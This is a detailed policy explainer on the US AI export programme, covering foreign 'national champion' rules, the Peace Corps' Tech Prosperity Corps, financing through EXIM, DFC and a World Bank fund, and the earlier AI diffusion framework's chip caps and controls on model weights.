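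There is also a security argument, which I find more convincing for third countries than for the champion's home country. If India uses an Indian model, its government can inspect the developer and bears much of the risk. But if Kenya buys a package that includes that model from a US government menu, it may assume that American officials trust every company involved. The US government has less power to investigate an Indian developer, or make it fix a problem, than an American one.

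But security can't justify all of the rule. The separate bar on countries of concern already keeps out Chinese and Russian developers, so the American ownership test mostly affects companies from friendly or neutral countries. The National Foreign Trade Council, which represents American companies that do business abroad, supported using "U.S. and allied AI" over less trustworthy alternatives in its comments to Commerce (NFTC, 2025), whereas the ownership test separates American companies from allied ones.

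The council also warned that a "zero-sum offering" would undermine efforts to export the full stack. It wrote before Commerce published the rules, which did leave foreign companies some opportunities. Still, the warning carries some weight because the council represents American exporters, who can lose a sale of chips, cloud services and security software if the buyer wants a foreign model that the package can't include.

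The economics are unattractive for the champion itself. Training a model costs about the same whether one country uses it or fifty do, so developers want to spread the cost over many customers. Suppose the tuberculosis model cost $30 million to develop, and each national contract brings in $6 million more than it costs to serve. The Indian company needs five such contracts to break even. Champion status helps it with only one, in India, where it least needs an American ambassador to introduce it to the health ministry.

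The status could still be worth having, because a package might bring the developer a referral to a federal lender or, if the deal needs an export licence, faster access to American chips. India is also a far larger market than most, so a contract there could be worth several elsewhere. A Kenyan developer in the same position would have much less to gain at home, and a country with no serious model developer or hardware maker would have no champion to nominate. The initiative is therefore most useful to countries that already have a strong AI industry and a large domestic market.

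Commerce could relax the home-country limit without abandoning the programme's aims. It already prefers cases where American involvement might sway a buyer considering technology from a country of concern. If the buyer would otherwise probably choose a Chinese system, an Indian model on American hardware seems a good result for the United States. Commerce could allow champions in such cases and refuse them where an American model has a good chance of winning.

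Another obstacle is that the anchor decides whether to propose a champion. An American company that sells its own models has little reason to give the model layer to a foreign competitor unless the buyer insists. A cloud or security company without a model to sell is a more likely sponsor. Either would take on extra work with little official guidance. The Department of Commerce's *FAQs* describes consortia as groups formed by "U.S. companies" and has no entry on foreign members or champions. The department does warn there that it may reject a package if the consortium can't confirm that it meets the ownership requirements.

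### Champions in the November packages

Commerce designated 33 packages on 16 November, but the published accounts don't establish whether any of them includes a National Champion Enterprise. IANS reported that 19 companies lead the 33 consortia and named Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake among them. These companies are anchors, which must be American, so their names don't show whether the consortia have foreign members. Neither IANS nor Stan mentioned a National Champion Enterprise.

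The Salesforce package gives a rough idea of how little room a foreign company may have. Salesforce supplies much of the stack, and Informatica, an American company, handles data governance. The package also uses models from outside developers, whom Stan didn't name. Some of them could be foreign, particularly if their models are open-weight, but having their models in the package wouldn't make them national champions.

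The initiative's name could easily mislead anyone looking for champions in the November news. Stan wrote that Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly about to become "AI national champions". EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen AI Firms* (2026), published on the day of the designations, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the government might name more than two dozen firms under the export programme, including Nvidia and possibly Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

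In the export programme, a National Champion Enterprise is by definition foreign. This excludes Nvidia, although it could well be America's national champion in the everyday sense of a company that its own government favours. Nvidia needs no exception to supply the chips for a package in any country that US export controls allow.

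## What is the US Tech Corps, and has it sent anyone abroad?

The US Tech Corps, now officially the Tech Prosperity Corps, is supposed to send Peace Corps volunteers to help other countries get American AI software working. For example, if a health ministry bought software to read chest X-rays, volunteers could help connect it to hospitals' records, teach doctors and nurses to use it, and notice when it makes mistakes. As of early December 2026, the Corps doesn't appear to have sent anyone abroad.

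Kratsios described the corps in New Delhi as "last-mile support" for countries that import American AI. Lowenkron and Eastland report in *US mulls sending graduates abroad to boost countries' reliance on American technology* that an unnamed US official told Bloomberg the corps was for countries without a national AI strategy or the operational capacity to adopt AI. The official also said the corps would try to steer countries towards American AI and away from Chinese technology.

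### What the volunteers would do

According to the Peace Corps' *Tech Prosperity Corps* page, a country can get volunteers if it already has a Peace Corps programme, buys AI through the export programme and asks for them. In its budget request for 2027, the Peace Corps reported that it had volunteers in 60 countries and invitations from 12 more. A buyer without a Peace Corps programme would have to wait for the agency to open one, even if the buyer was very short of technical staff.

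The volunteers would work mainly on the application layer of the AI stack. The Peace Corps gives three sample assignments:

- In schools, volunteers would help teachers use AI to plan lessons that fit the national curriculum.
- In national or regional health offices, they would work with staff to build models for analysing data, using the American AI that the country has bought.
- In agricultural extension offices, which advise farmers, they would set up ways to check and improve the data that AI models learn from.

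In a longer example, a country buys a hospital system that transcribes consultations, helps with diagnosis and handles paperwork. Volunteers fit it into a local hospital's routines, train the staff, write rules for data and privacy, and help adapt the system to the local language.

Postings last 12 to 27 months, including three months of training in the host country at the start. Volunteers get housing, healthcare, a living stipend and a payment at the end. They must be adult US citizens, pass medical and legal checks, and have a two-year or four-year degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, or comparable work experience. They don't need to have studied computer science.

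These requirements are modest for the jobs described. A recent biology graduate could qualify, but would probably struggle to write a hospital's privacy rules without help. The Peace Corps plans to provide that help through mentors. Experienced technologists can advise projects online for 5 to 15 hours a week under its existing Virtual Service Pilot, and the companies that supply the applications may have their own engineers on site. The quality of the volunteers' work would therefore depend heavily on their mentors, some of whom may work for the company that sold the system.

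### How big is the target?

The official told Bloomberg that the Tech Corps was aiming for up to 5,000 volunteers and advisers over five years, and 500 people in the first cohort. The Peace Corps (2026) gave neither number when it launched the Tech Corps on 20 February.

Even the first cohort of 500 would be a big addition to the Peace Corps, which had 3,322 people in service on 30 September 2025. It averaged about 55 people per country, so 500 more would equal about nine average-sized country programmes. When the Peace Corps (2026) returned to Palau in July after eight years, its first group there had nine volunteers.

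The 5,000 figure is harder to compare because it is a five-year total, while the 3,322 is a headcount on one day. If 1,000 people joined the Tech Corps each year and all of them went abroad for 27 months, about 2,250 would eventually be serving at any one time, roughly two thirds of the Peace Corps' size in September 2025. If they stayed for 12 months, 1,000 would be serving at any one time.

But the official was counting advisers as well as volunteers, and Lowenkron and Eastland gave no breakdown. The plan includes senior experts who would mentor the volunteers remotely. The Peace Corps doesn't class people in its virtual pilot, which arranged 1,301 virtual engagements in its first five years, as volunteers. If remote advisers made up much of the 5,000, the target would be much easier to reach, but far fewer people would be working in clinics and schools.

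The Peace Corps already has trouble finding volunteers. It had more than 7,000 until March 2020, when it brought them all home because of COVID-19. Igoe (2026) reports in *Trump hasn't killed the Peace Corps. Can he save it?* that it has never recovered. In September 2025 its inspector general reported that 40 per cent of recruiter posts were vacant. A former senior official told Igoe that the agency loses more applicants at medical clearance than at any other stage. In Guyana, host families spent time and money preparing for volunteers, but too few arrived.

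Before Kratsios announced the Tech Corps, the Peace Corps had already set a goal of 8,000 volunteers by 2030. The new corps could help meet that goal if it attracts engineers who would never have considered teaching English in a village. It could also compete with the rest of the agency for the same science graduates.

Money is another constraint. The Peace Corps requested $430.5 million for the 2027 fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2026. That is $20 million more than in 2026 but only returns the budget to its 2025 level. The agency wants the increase for recruitment, medical clearance, higher payments to returning volunteers and inflation, among other things. Its budget table has no line for the Tech Corps.

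The Peace Corps put the cost of its overseas posts at $154 million in fiscal 2025, or about $46,000 for each person in service at the end of that year. At that rate, a first cohort of 500 Tech Corps volunteers would cost roughly $23 million a year, more than the whole increase. The cost could be lower because the Peace Corps already has offices and medical staff in the host countries. The official told Bloomberg that corporations and charities would contribute funding, but Lowenkron and Eastland reported no donors or amounts.

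### The missed autumn start

The Peace Corps had hoped to announce the first openings as early as spring 2026 and have volunteers abroad as early as that autumn, but both dates depended on the first sales under the export programme. It planned to take applications only after identifying the first placements. In June, interested people could still only sign up for updates, and the Peace Corps had not named any host countries.

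There is no public sign that this changed in the following months. On 2 December, *The Trump administration wants Peace Corps volunteers to promote AI tech companies* (Cravens, 2026) still described what the corps "would" do. A handful of volunteers could have left without much publicity, but this is unlikely, because a country could hardly have bought a package through the programme before the first designations on 16 November.

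Recruitment adds to the delay. The Peace Corps usually takes six to 12 months to get someone from application to departure, and training in the host country takes up to three more months. The table applies those times to two cases. In the first, a country buys a package and the Peace Corps opens applications on the day of the designations. In the second, which uses invented dates, the first sale comes at the start of February 2027 and applications open a month later.

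| Step | No delay after designation | First sale in February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications open | Mid-November 2026 | March 2027 |
| Volunteers leave the United States | Mid-May to mid-November 2027 | September 2027 to March 2028 |
| Volunteers finish training | Mid-August 2027 to mid-February 2028 | December 2027 to June 2028 |

Even with an immediate sale, the first new recruits would normally start work in August 2027 at the earliest. The Peace Corps told Congress that volunteers would play "a key role" in the AI export initiative in fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. That could still happen on a small scale, because the agency allows some serving volunteers to extend for a year in another country, and a few with technical skills might move to a Tech Corps project. Remote advisers could presumably also start sooner than people who have to move abroad. A first cohort of 500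 in 2027 looks very unlikely, because it would require many placements as well as many recruits. At the Peace Corps' average of 55 people per country, it would need about nine buyers.

It makes sense to wait for sales because volunteers can't install a system that nobody has bought. But if the Peace Corps starts recruiting only after a sale, a ministry could have its new software for most of a year before volunteers arrive, and it would probably need help most in the first months. Recruiting earlier could shorten the wait, but the Peace Corps would risk having no placements for the technologists it recruits.

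### Would the volunteers be salespeople?

Critics object mainly to the link between volunteers and particular products. Roth (2026) called the recruits "de facto Silicon Valley salespeople" in *The Peace Corps is recruiting volunteers to sell AI to developing nations*. Kelsey Quinn of the New Lines Institute, a think tank, told Roth that the Peace Corps had worked on technology before but that the "commercial structure" was different. Earlier volunteers taught science and technology to girls in Zambia, for example, while the new ones would help a country adopt specific American products it had bought. Meicen Sun, who teaches at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, expected the new volunteers to be "on-the-ground promoters" of American technology.

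Cravens, who writes about volunteering and has worked on development projects that use technology, called the scheme "corporate shilling". She fears that communities will learn to rely on unreliable tools that may not be the best ones for them, and she asks where the guidelines for ethical use are.

The Peace Corps has always served American foreign policy to some extent. President Kennedy founded it during the Cold War, partly to win over countries that had not sided with the United States. "Salespeople" also poorly describes most of the sample assignments. A volunteer who teaches nurses to use a system their hospital already owns is helping the hospital benefit from what it bought. The host government also has to ask for the volunteer.

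But one of the Peace Corps' own examples goes beyond this, and here the critics are right to worry. Volunteers help an education ministry work out where AI tools would have the most impact, "informing the applications procured". They would be advising on a purchase while people from technology companies mentored them, and the Peace Corps mentions jobs with the developers as an option after service. A ministry would want an adviser who felt free to recommend a Chinese product, a local one or none at all. The Peace Corps' FAQ doesn't cover this situation, and the official who spoke to Bloomberg wanted countries to rely more on American technology.

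The Peace Corps does not seem to have answered the charge directly. In the launch release, its acting director, Richard Swarttz, said in general terms that volunteers had been exchanging skills with local communities since 1961 and that the Tech Corps would bring the benefits of AI to partner countries. This is a reasonable defence of teaching people to use AI, but it doesn't cover what a volunteer should do when the American product suits a clinic badly.

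The National Peace Corps Association, a separate non-profit that represents current and former volunteers, was cautiously supportive. In its *Peace Corps Launches Tech Prosperity Corps Initiative* (2026), the association's president, Carla Brown, said she understood that traditional service would "stay on course" and that the new corps would be an additional opportunity. She promised that the association would monitor the new corps' progress and impact. Brown was speaking on launch day, five days before Roth's article, and was mainly reassuring volunteers that the Tech Corps would not push out other work. Whether it does will depend on who pays for it, because the Peace Corps has requested no separate money. The association's later magazine article, *Hard Corps*, presented the Tech Corps as part of the Peace Corps' "continuing legacy" and didn't discuss the commercial link.

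Quinn also thinks the scheme could backfire. She told Roth that drastic US cuts to foreign aid, together with the scheme's tie to American exports, could make governments suspicious and more inclined to hedge between suppliers. According to MIT FutureTech's *The U.S. Launches a Peace Corps for AI to Compete With China* (2026), Sun doubts that the scheme will catch on, because Chinese companies have had more than a decade to build local ties and trust. These are predictions, as the corps is not known to have placed anyone yet, and host governments may simply welcome the free help. The Peace Corps could remove much of the suspicion by keeping volunteers out of purchasing decisions and publishing which companies fund or mentor each placement.

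## Who pays, and what is the World Bank fund?

A country has to buy an American AI package before it can ask for Tech Corps volunteers, and many developing countries would have to borrow to buy one. US agencies mainly offer loans, guarantees and insurance, under powers they had before the New Delhi summit. The World Bank fund could give grants instead, as the bank's trust funds usually do. But more than nine months after Kratsios announced the fund, neither the Treasury Department nor the World Bank appears to have published even its name.

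### What is known about the World Bank fund

The two official one-line descriptions of the fund differ. According to the White House, Treasury "is launching" it to help countries "overcome AI adoption barriers". Kratsios listed it among programmes to help developing countries with financing "as they import the American AI stack". A fund for overcoming adoption barriers might train nurses or pay for a hospital's internet connection, whoever supplied the software. If the fund were instead for American imports, it would run into World Bank rules on purchasing.

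Treasury and the World Bank have apparently not published:

- the fund's official name and legal form;
- its size, the US contribution and any other donors;
- which countries can apply and what they can spend the money on;
- who chooses the projects, and whether anyone has approved one.

For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, U.S. Treasury's *International Programs Congressional Budget Justification FY 2027* requests $866.7 million for the World Bank's arm for the poorest countries, but no separate amount for an AI fund. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned neither AI nor the fund when he set out American priorities for the World Bank in April, in *Statement by Scott Bessent* (2026). He wanted the Bank to do more on energy and critical minerals, and to return to its core mission of reducing poverty and increasing growth.

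This doesn't prove that Treasury has dropped the idea. It has a flexible budget line for contributions to international institutions and the trust funds they manage, with "emerging technologies" listed as one possible use. Congress provided $75 million for this line in 2026, and Treasury requested $32.3 million for 2027. But the line must also cover other needs, such as disaster insurance in the Caribbean. Even if Treasury gave the whole 2027 request to an AI fund, that would cover only about 6 per cent of a single $500 million package.

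Treasury could support more spending by guaranteeing loans. Using authority that Congress gave it for 2024 and 2025, it used $31 million to back $3 billion of guarantees: $2 billion with the World Bank for energy and infrastructure in India and Indonesia, and $1 billion with the Asian Development Bank. The $31 million was enough because it only had to cover expected losses. The borrowers still have to repay the loans. Treasury is asking Congress to restore its authority to make these guarantees.

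### How a World Bank trust fund works

A trust fund is money that donors give the World Bank to manage for an agreed purpose. In its guide for donors, the World Bank (2024) reported that it received $6.5 billion for trust funds in its 2024 fiscal year. More than 150 donors take part, most of them governments.

The donor and the Bank first sign an administration agreement, which sets out the fund's purpose, the activities it can pay for and its end date. The Bank then holds the money. It can spend some on its own work, such as research and advice, and grant the rest, typically to governments that run the projects themselves. The Bank makes signed agreements available to the public under its information policy. If the AI fund is an ordinary trust fund, a signed agreement would settle most of the open questions.

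Treasury also has to decide early whether it wants partners, because the Bank can't convert a single-donor fund into a shared one later. If Treasury set up a single-donor fund, Japan or South Korea, for example, could not join it. A fund for several donors can start with one if others plan to join.

### Could the fund favour American suppliers?

An ordinary trust fund can't reserve contracts for American companies. The World Bank refuses contributions that impose "nationality restrictions on procurement" and trust funds that give the donor an unfair advantage. If an AI company wanted to contribute, the Bank would look especially closely at what the company stood to gain.

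Donors to a shared fund also have limited control over where their money goes. Under the World Bank's *Guidance on Managing Targeted Funding for Umbrella 2.0 Programs*, a donor can express a non-binding preference for a sector, theme or region, but not for a specific project. Donors also can't list places or activities to avoid. The United States could therefore ask for health projects in East Africa, but not direct the Bank to buy Salesforce's package for Kenya. A donor can finance a chosen World Bank project through a separate trust fund, but the ban on nationality restrictions applies to that fund too.

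The government that receives the money normally does the buying. The World Bank's *Procurement Regulations* (2025) are meant to help it get "value for money with integrity". Value for money doesn't have to mean the lowest price, so an American company could win with a higher bid. Suppose a health ministry gets two bids for a system that reads chest X-rays. The figures are invented, and each bid's price score is the lowest price divided by that bid's price, times 100.

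| | American bid | Chinese bid |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $20 million | $15 million |
| Price score | 75 | 100 |
| Quality score | 90 | 70 |
| Total if quality counts for 30 per cent | 79.5 | 91 |
| Total if quality counts for 70 per cent | 85.5 | 79 |

The American bid wins once quality counts for more than about 56 per cent of the total. The ministry would not need to mention nationality, and a French or Korean company with a good product would also benefit.

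Treasury is pushing for this kind of change across the World Bank. Bessent welcomed the Bank's growing use of quality criteria, asked it to make them mandatory for more contracts, and called for closer scrutiny of bids from state-owned companies. Weighing quality heavily makes sense in a hospital system, where a cheap product that misses tuberculosis could cost more in the end. But Treasury has also proposed that US law require its representatives to seek reforms "that result in U.S. firms winning more procurement contracts". Other Bank members may be less willing to support reforms that Washington judges by how many contracts its own companies win.

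Treasury might have more freedom with a financial intermediary fund, for which the World Bank provides administrative, financial or operational services. The Bank has a separate policy for these funds, so the ban that covers ordinary trust funds may not apply to them. If all the donors to a shared ordinary trust fund ask, the Bank can in exceptional cases transfer money to another organisation, which then follows its own rules. But the Bank would still have to accept the original contribution, so this looks like a poor way around the ban.

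A simpler plan would use the fund for things that make American sales easier. The fund could pay for training, patient-data rules or a reliable power supply, while EXIM lent the ministry money for American equipment. This fits the White House's phrase about adoption barriers. It would also help Chinese suppliers, who need trained staff and electricity as much as American ones do.

The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) promotes cheap tools that run on everyday devices and solve specific local problems. Its *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that importing AI tools isn't enough and that countries must adapt them to local languages and institutions. Some American packages could meet that standard, since Kratsios also promised to work with local languages and data. But Bank staff who hold these views might well advise a ministry to start with an application on nurses' phones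 and leave a data centre for later.

Governments can also borrow from the Bank for digital projects without the new fund. The World Bank's *Digital and AI* (2024) page, updated in October 2026, reports a record $6 billion of digital lending across more than 60 projects. Unless the American contribution is large, it will add little to this work.

### What EXIM changed

EXIM has published much more about its part. Nextgov/FCW's *Export-Import Bank set to consider framework backing US AI exports* (2026) reported that the bank's board would vote on a plan to support sales of American AI systems abroad. EXIM (2026) launched the ExportAI Initiative on 21 May and has since renamed it ExportSI. Three months before the launch, Kratsios had listed EXIM among the institutions that had already "initiated new AI-focused programs". He may have meant the bank's existing work, because EXIM (2025) had said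 in October 2025 that Congress had told it to increase financing for AI exports.

EXIM offers the same kinds of support for these exports as for others. Its page about the initiative lists insurance and loan guarantees for medium-term deals, and direct loans and loan guarantees for long-term ones. Insurance compensates the exporter or its bank if the foreign customer doesn't pay. With a guarantee, a commercial bank lends to the customer and EXIM covers the bank's loss if the customer defaults. With a direct loan, EXIM itself lends to the customer.

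The customer has to repay in every case. A Techstrong.ai report, *Trump administration moves to finance global adoption of US AI*, also distinguishes these tools from direct subsidies. Government backing can still get a buyer a lower interest rate, more time to repay, or a loan that no commercial bank would have made alone.

The main change is that EXIM now accepts some foreign content in AI exports that the Commerce Department has designated. EXIM exists to support American jobs, so the amount it will finance depends partly on how much of an export comes from the United States. This can reduce financing for packages built around chips made in Taiwan. In the bank's example, the change adds more than $80 million, or roughly a third, to its support. The bank doesn't state the starting amount, but the figures imply an increase from about $240 million to about $320 million.

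Designation may be worth more than the Commerce Department's rules suggest. Under those rules, the department commits only to passing financing requests on faster, but EXIM can offer a larger loan for "Commerce-designated" technologies. EXIM doesn't explain whether these are the same as the packages on Commerce's list. If they are, no exporter could have used the better terms before the first designations on 16 November.

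EXIM also used to require exporters to certify in detail where the content of their products came from, but now accepts a simpler statement. This should help small software companies in particular, but EXIM will depend more on what exporters tell it. Commerce also relies largely on companies' documents, so a false figure could get past both agencies.

EXIM still requires a "reasonable assurance of repayment", which some of the countries that most need help will struggle to give. If the chips need an export licence, the exporter still has to get it first.

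### What the other agencies can offer

DFC backs private projects, so it is more likely to lend to a company that builds a data centre than to a health ministry. *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, by the law firm Baker Botts, lists equity investments, co-financing and political risk insurance among the programme's federal tools. These three suit DFC best. In an equity investment, DFC buys part of a company and shares its profits and losses. Political risk insurance can protect an investor if, for example, a government seizes the data centre. Kratsios gave no amount for DFC's AI programme.

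The Trade and Development Agency (USTDA) works at an earlier stage. It can pay for a study of whether a country has the power, network and customers for a data centre, and what the centre would cost. USTDA's *Congressional Budget Justification for Fiscal Year 2027* lists American AI leadership among the agency's priorities, alongside critical minerals, nuclear technology, natural gas and transport. Studies are cheap compared with construction, so even a modest budget could start several AI projects. They also give American companies an early chance to influence what a country buys.

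The Millennium Challenge Corporation would be the most attractive source for a poor country because it gives grants, but its budget is shrinking. The anti-poverty group ONE reports that the administration requested $609 million for the corporation in fiscal 2027, a cut of $221 million. The administration also wants to take back $385 million, already provided by Congress, from programmes that don't match its priorities. Funding for AI may survive the cuts, but Kratsios didn't say how much the corporation would spend on it.

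The State Department is the only agency here with a definite figure for AI, which is $200 million for its Edge AI programme for smartphones in the Indo-Pacific. "Edge AI" runs on or near the user's device, so the programme has more in common with the World Bank's small AI than with a package built around a data centre. Its reach depends on how the department spends the money. For illustration, if phones were priced at $100, the department could buy 2 million outright, or cover a fifth of the price of 10 million and leave buyers to pay the other $80.

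The White House also named the Small Business Administration, which helps small American companies get loans and investment. It could help a 30-person company in Ohio hire engineers for a foreign order. It wouldn't lend to the foreign ministry placing the order, so it doesn't directly address the financing obstacle Kratsios described.

### How much of the money is new?

Most of what US agencies have announced is existing authority with a new label or better terms.

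| Source | Main form of support | Amount announced for AI | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank fund | Probably grants | None | The fund, if Treasury and the Bank set it up |
| EXIM | Loans, guarantees, insurance | "Potentially billions" | Looser content rules and less paperwork |
| DFC | Loans, equity, insurance | None in New Delhi | An AI programme without published terms |
| Trade and Development Agency | Studies and technical assistance | None in New Delhi | AI as one of several priorities |
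| Millennium Challenge Corporation | Grants | None in New Delhi | An AI programme without published terms |
| State Department | Smartphone programme | $200 million | The programme; the source of the money is unclear |
| Small Business Administration | Help for small US companies | None in New Delhi | An AI programme without published terms |

The large numbers in news reports are mostly lending limits. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* puts EXIM's unused lending capacity at more than $100 billion. That capacity covers loans and guarantees for all kinds of exports, so money lent for chips is unavailable for aircraft or power stations. Applicants must also propose sound projects before EXIM can lend. DFC has a limit of $180 billion, according to ONE, which covers its whole portfolio, including existing commitments.

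Unused capacity also suggests that a shortage of lending authority didn't hold back AI exports through EXIM. A country may have lacked a creditworthy buyer or a workable project, or the equipment may have had too much foreign content. EXIM's changes help with the last problem, so they could lead to sales even though Congress has added no money.

Grants are scarcer, and the administration is seeking to reduce them. In its 2027 budget, the White House requested 30 per cent less than in 2026 for the State Department and other international programmes. Treasury's request for the World Bank's arm for the poorest countries was down by almost $200 million. If Congress agrees, countries too poor to borrow from EXIM will have fewer sources of funding, and a small AI fund would not make up the difference.

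Designation doesn't guarantee any of this financing, although the America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* says the consortia "will then receive" financial support. *Promoting the Stack*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, quotes a condition in the AI Action Plan that agencies should help with deals that meet US-approved security requirements.

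### A $500 million example

Suppose a health ministry wants its own AI system for all the country's hospitals. It chooses a $500 million package from a consortium that Commerce has designated, and BIS has already issued any licences the chips need. This example uses invented figures and assumes that the World Bank fund is open and gives grants.

| Part of the package | Cost | Who provides the money |
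|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers, software and installation from the consortium | $400 million | EXIM lends $320 million; the ministry pays $80 million |
| Building and power supply, which a local company will own | $70 million | DFC lends the company $50 million; its owners invest $20 million |
| Staff training and preparation of old X-ray records | $30 million | The World Bank fund grants $20 million; the ministry pays $10 million |
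| Total | $500 million | |

The $400 million of technology includes $240 million of US content. If EXIM financed only that part, the ministry would have to pay the other $160 million upfront. The new rules let EXIM also finance $80 million of foreign content, which halves the upfront payment to $80 million.

The ministry can't simply hand the training work to the consortium, because World Bank money comes with the Bank's purchasing rules. It might have to hold a tender, which a local university or an Indian company could win. If the country has a Millennium Challenge programme, a grant from it could replace some of the World Bank money. The table doesn't include a feasibility study that the Trade and Development Agency might have paid for beforehand, perhaps for $1 million.

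Suppose the EXIM loan runs for ten years at 5 per cent interest, and the ministry repays $32 million of principal each year. Its first annual payment is $48 million, including $16 million in interest. The interest falls as the debt shrinks and totals $88 million over the ten years. Including the money it paid at the start, the ministry spends $498 million, almost the full price of the package.

It also has to pay the local company to use the building and power supply, and the company will need that income to repay DFC. The $20 million grant is the only part of the financing that nobody has to repay or expects to earn back. EXIM's help spreads the cost over time, which is valuable because few health ministries could pay $400 million at once, but it doesn't make the system much cheaper.

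The loan may also outlast the chips. If they need replacing after five years, the ministry will still owe EXIM $160 million for the old ones when it has to pay for new ones. A five-year loan would avoid this, but at the same interest rate it would raise the first annual payment to $80 million.

If the ministry stops paying after five years, the American companies lose nothing on the equipment, because they received their money on delivery. EXIM is still owed $160 million plus any further interest. If a commercial bank had made the loan with a full EXIM guarantee, EXIM would pay the bank and then try to collect from the ministry. American taxpayers cover any loss that EXIM's fees and reserves don't.

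The ministry would still owe the money, and a default could make it harder for the whole government to borrow. The United States and other creditor governments might agree to reduce or delay the payments. The U.S. Treasury requested $52 million for such debt restructuring in 2027, partly to cover the costs to American lending agencies.

DFC's $50 million loan is a separate contract with the local company, so the ministry doesn't owe that money unless it has guaranteed the loan. But if the ministry also stops paying for the building, the company loses its main tenant and may fail. The owners would normally lose their $20 million first, and DFC would then lose whatever it couldn't recover by selling the building and power equipment.

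Neither lender could recover much by seizing five-year-old chips. EXIM therefore has to judge mainly whether the ministry can keep paying for ten years. DFC has to judge mainly whether the local company can survive if the ministry stops paying. A middle-income country with steady tax revenue could probably satisfy both lenders. A poorer country may have to buy a much smaller system, or wait to learn whether the World Bank fund will give grants and how large they will be.

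## Did the package replace the AI diffusion framework?

The $500 million example assumed that BIS had already issued any export licences the chips needed. Whether chips need a licence depends on where they are going, who will own them and who will use them. BIS changed its rules on all three points in November 2026.

The export package did not replace the AI diffusion framework, although the order of events makes it look that way. BIS published the framework in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide and capped many countries' purchases. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was abandoning the framework, and in July Trump ordered Commerce to start promoting AI exports. Because the package promotes sales rather than restricting them, it can't serve the framework's purpose. The closest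 thing to a replacement is the export-control rule of November 2026, which serves only part of that purpose.

### What the framework required

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) begins with the trade-off between the risks and benefits of advanced AI. US officials expected it to help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons, and to support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. They also expected large benefits, in healthcare for example, if trustworthy organisations ran the technology securely. BIS therefore tried to steer where AI chips went without stopping the trade.

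AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, reproduces the regulations as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). They required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to any country, and then relaxed this requirement by different amounts for three groups:

- Close allies. Buyers from 18 places, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could import chips without applying for a licence. They had to sign a promise not to pass the chips on without permission.
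- Arms-embargoed countries. These were Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, which the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists as China, Russia, Iran and 19 others. BIS would normally refuse a licence.
- Everyone else. India, Israel, Poland, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya all belonged to this middle group. BIS would normally grant licences until a country reached its cap and refuse them after that.

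The framework's restrictions depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where its data centre was. An Indian company's data centre in Germany, for example, would not have qualified for the exemption for allies, and BIS would have treated a Chinese company's data centre in Brazil like one in China.

### How many chips did the cap allow?

BIS set the cap at 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for each country in the middle group. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip when BIS wrote the rule, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

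- One H100: 989 × 16 = about 15,800 TPP
- One country's cap: 790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

The cap, equivalent to 50,000 H100s, covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027. Because it limited total computing power, a country that bought chips four times as fast as the H100 would have reached it after 12,500 chips. A country could double the cap to the equivalent of 100,000 H100s by giving the US government certain assurances.

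The diffusion framework let any one buyer outside the countries under a US arms embargo receive up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) of chips a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. A university or a hospital group would rarely have needed more.

Large data-centre operators could avoid the country caps by becoming "validated end users", companies that BIS had vetted in advance. A company from the United States or an allied country could get a universal authorisation, which covered data centres almost anywhere. A company with this authorisation could put no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million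 H100s could have installed up to 70,000 of them in India.

A company from the middle group could apply for a national authorisation, which covered one country at a time, but its government needed an arrangement with the United States. The company's limit in each country would have risen from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027.

None of these chips counted towards the country's cap, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains. One American cloud company could therefore have installed more chips in India than the cap allowed for all unauthorised buyers there combined. The cap would have mattered most to governments and local companies that wanted to own a large data centre but couldn't get an authorisation.

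Authorised operators had to meet demanding security conditions, which included keeping windows out of server rooms, vetting staff for links to Chinese intelligence, and having either constant guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. They also had to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies in the arms-embargoed group. This last condition served one of the export programme's aims and was in one respect stricter than the programme's own rules. Commerce keeps Chinese companies out of the packages it designates, but its call for proposals doesn't stop the buyer from also running Chinese chips.

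### Controls on models

The framework also covered model weights, the trained parameters that let anyone with a copy run a model. BIS would have required a licence to send the weights of the most capable closed models abroad, and would normally have refused one for recipients from outside the United States and the 18 allies.

Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open-weight model. There is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download one that is just as good, so the control would have loosened automatically as open-weight models improved.

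Selling access to a model was much easier than handing over its weights. An American developer, for example, could have kept its model in a secure, American-run data centre in Mumbai and let Indian hospitals use it, but it could not normally have given the Indian health ministry a copy.

### The arguments over the framework

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, described the framework as a compromise between controlling powerful AI, promoting American products and having leverage over other governments. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, they criticised many of its details but thought its basic structure made sense.

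Their argument about control starts with smuggling. A company can get chips into China by setting up a business in a country where no licence is required, buying the chips there and shipping them on. Partly to stop this, the United States began requiring licences for parts of Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023. Smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. If BIS adds countries one at a time, smugglers can keep moving to uncontrolled ones, which a worldwide requirement would prevent.

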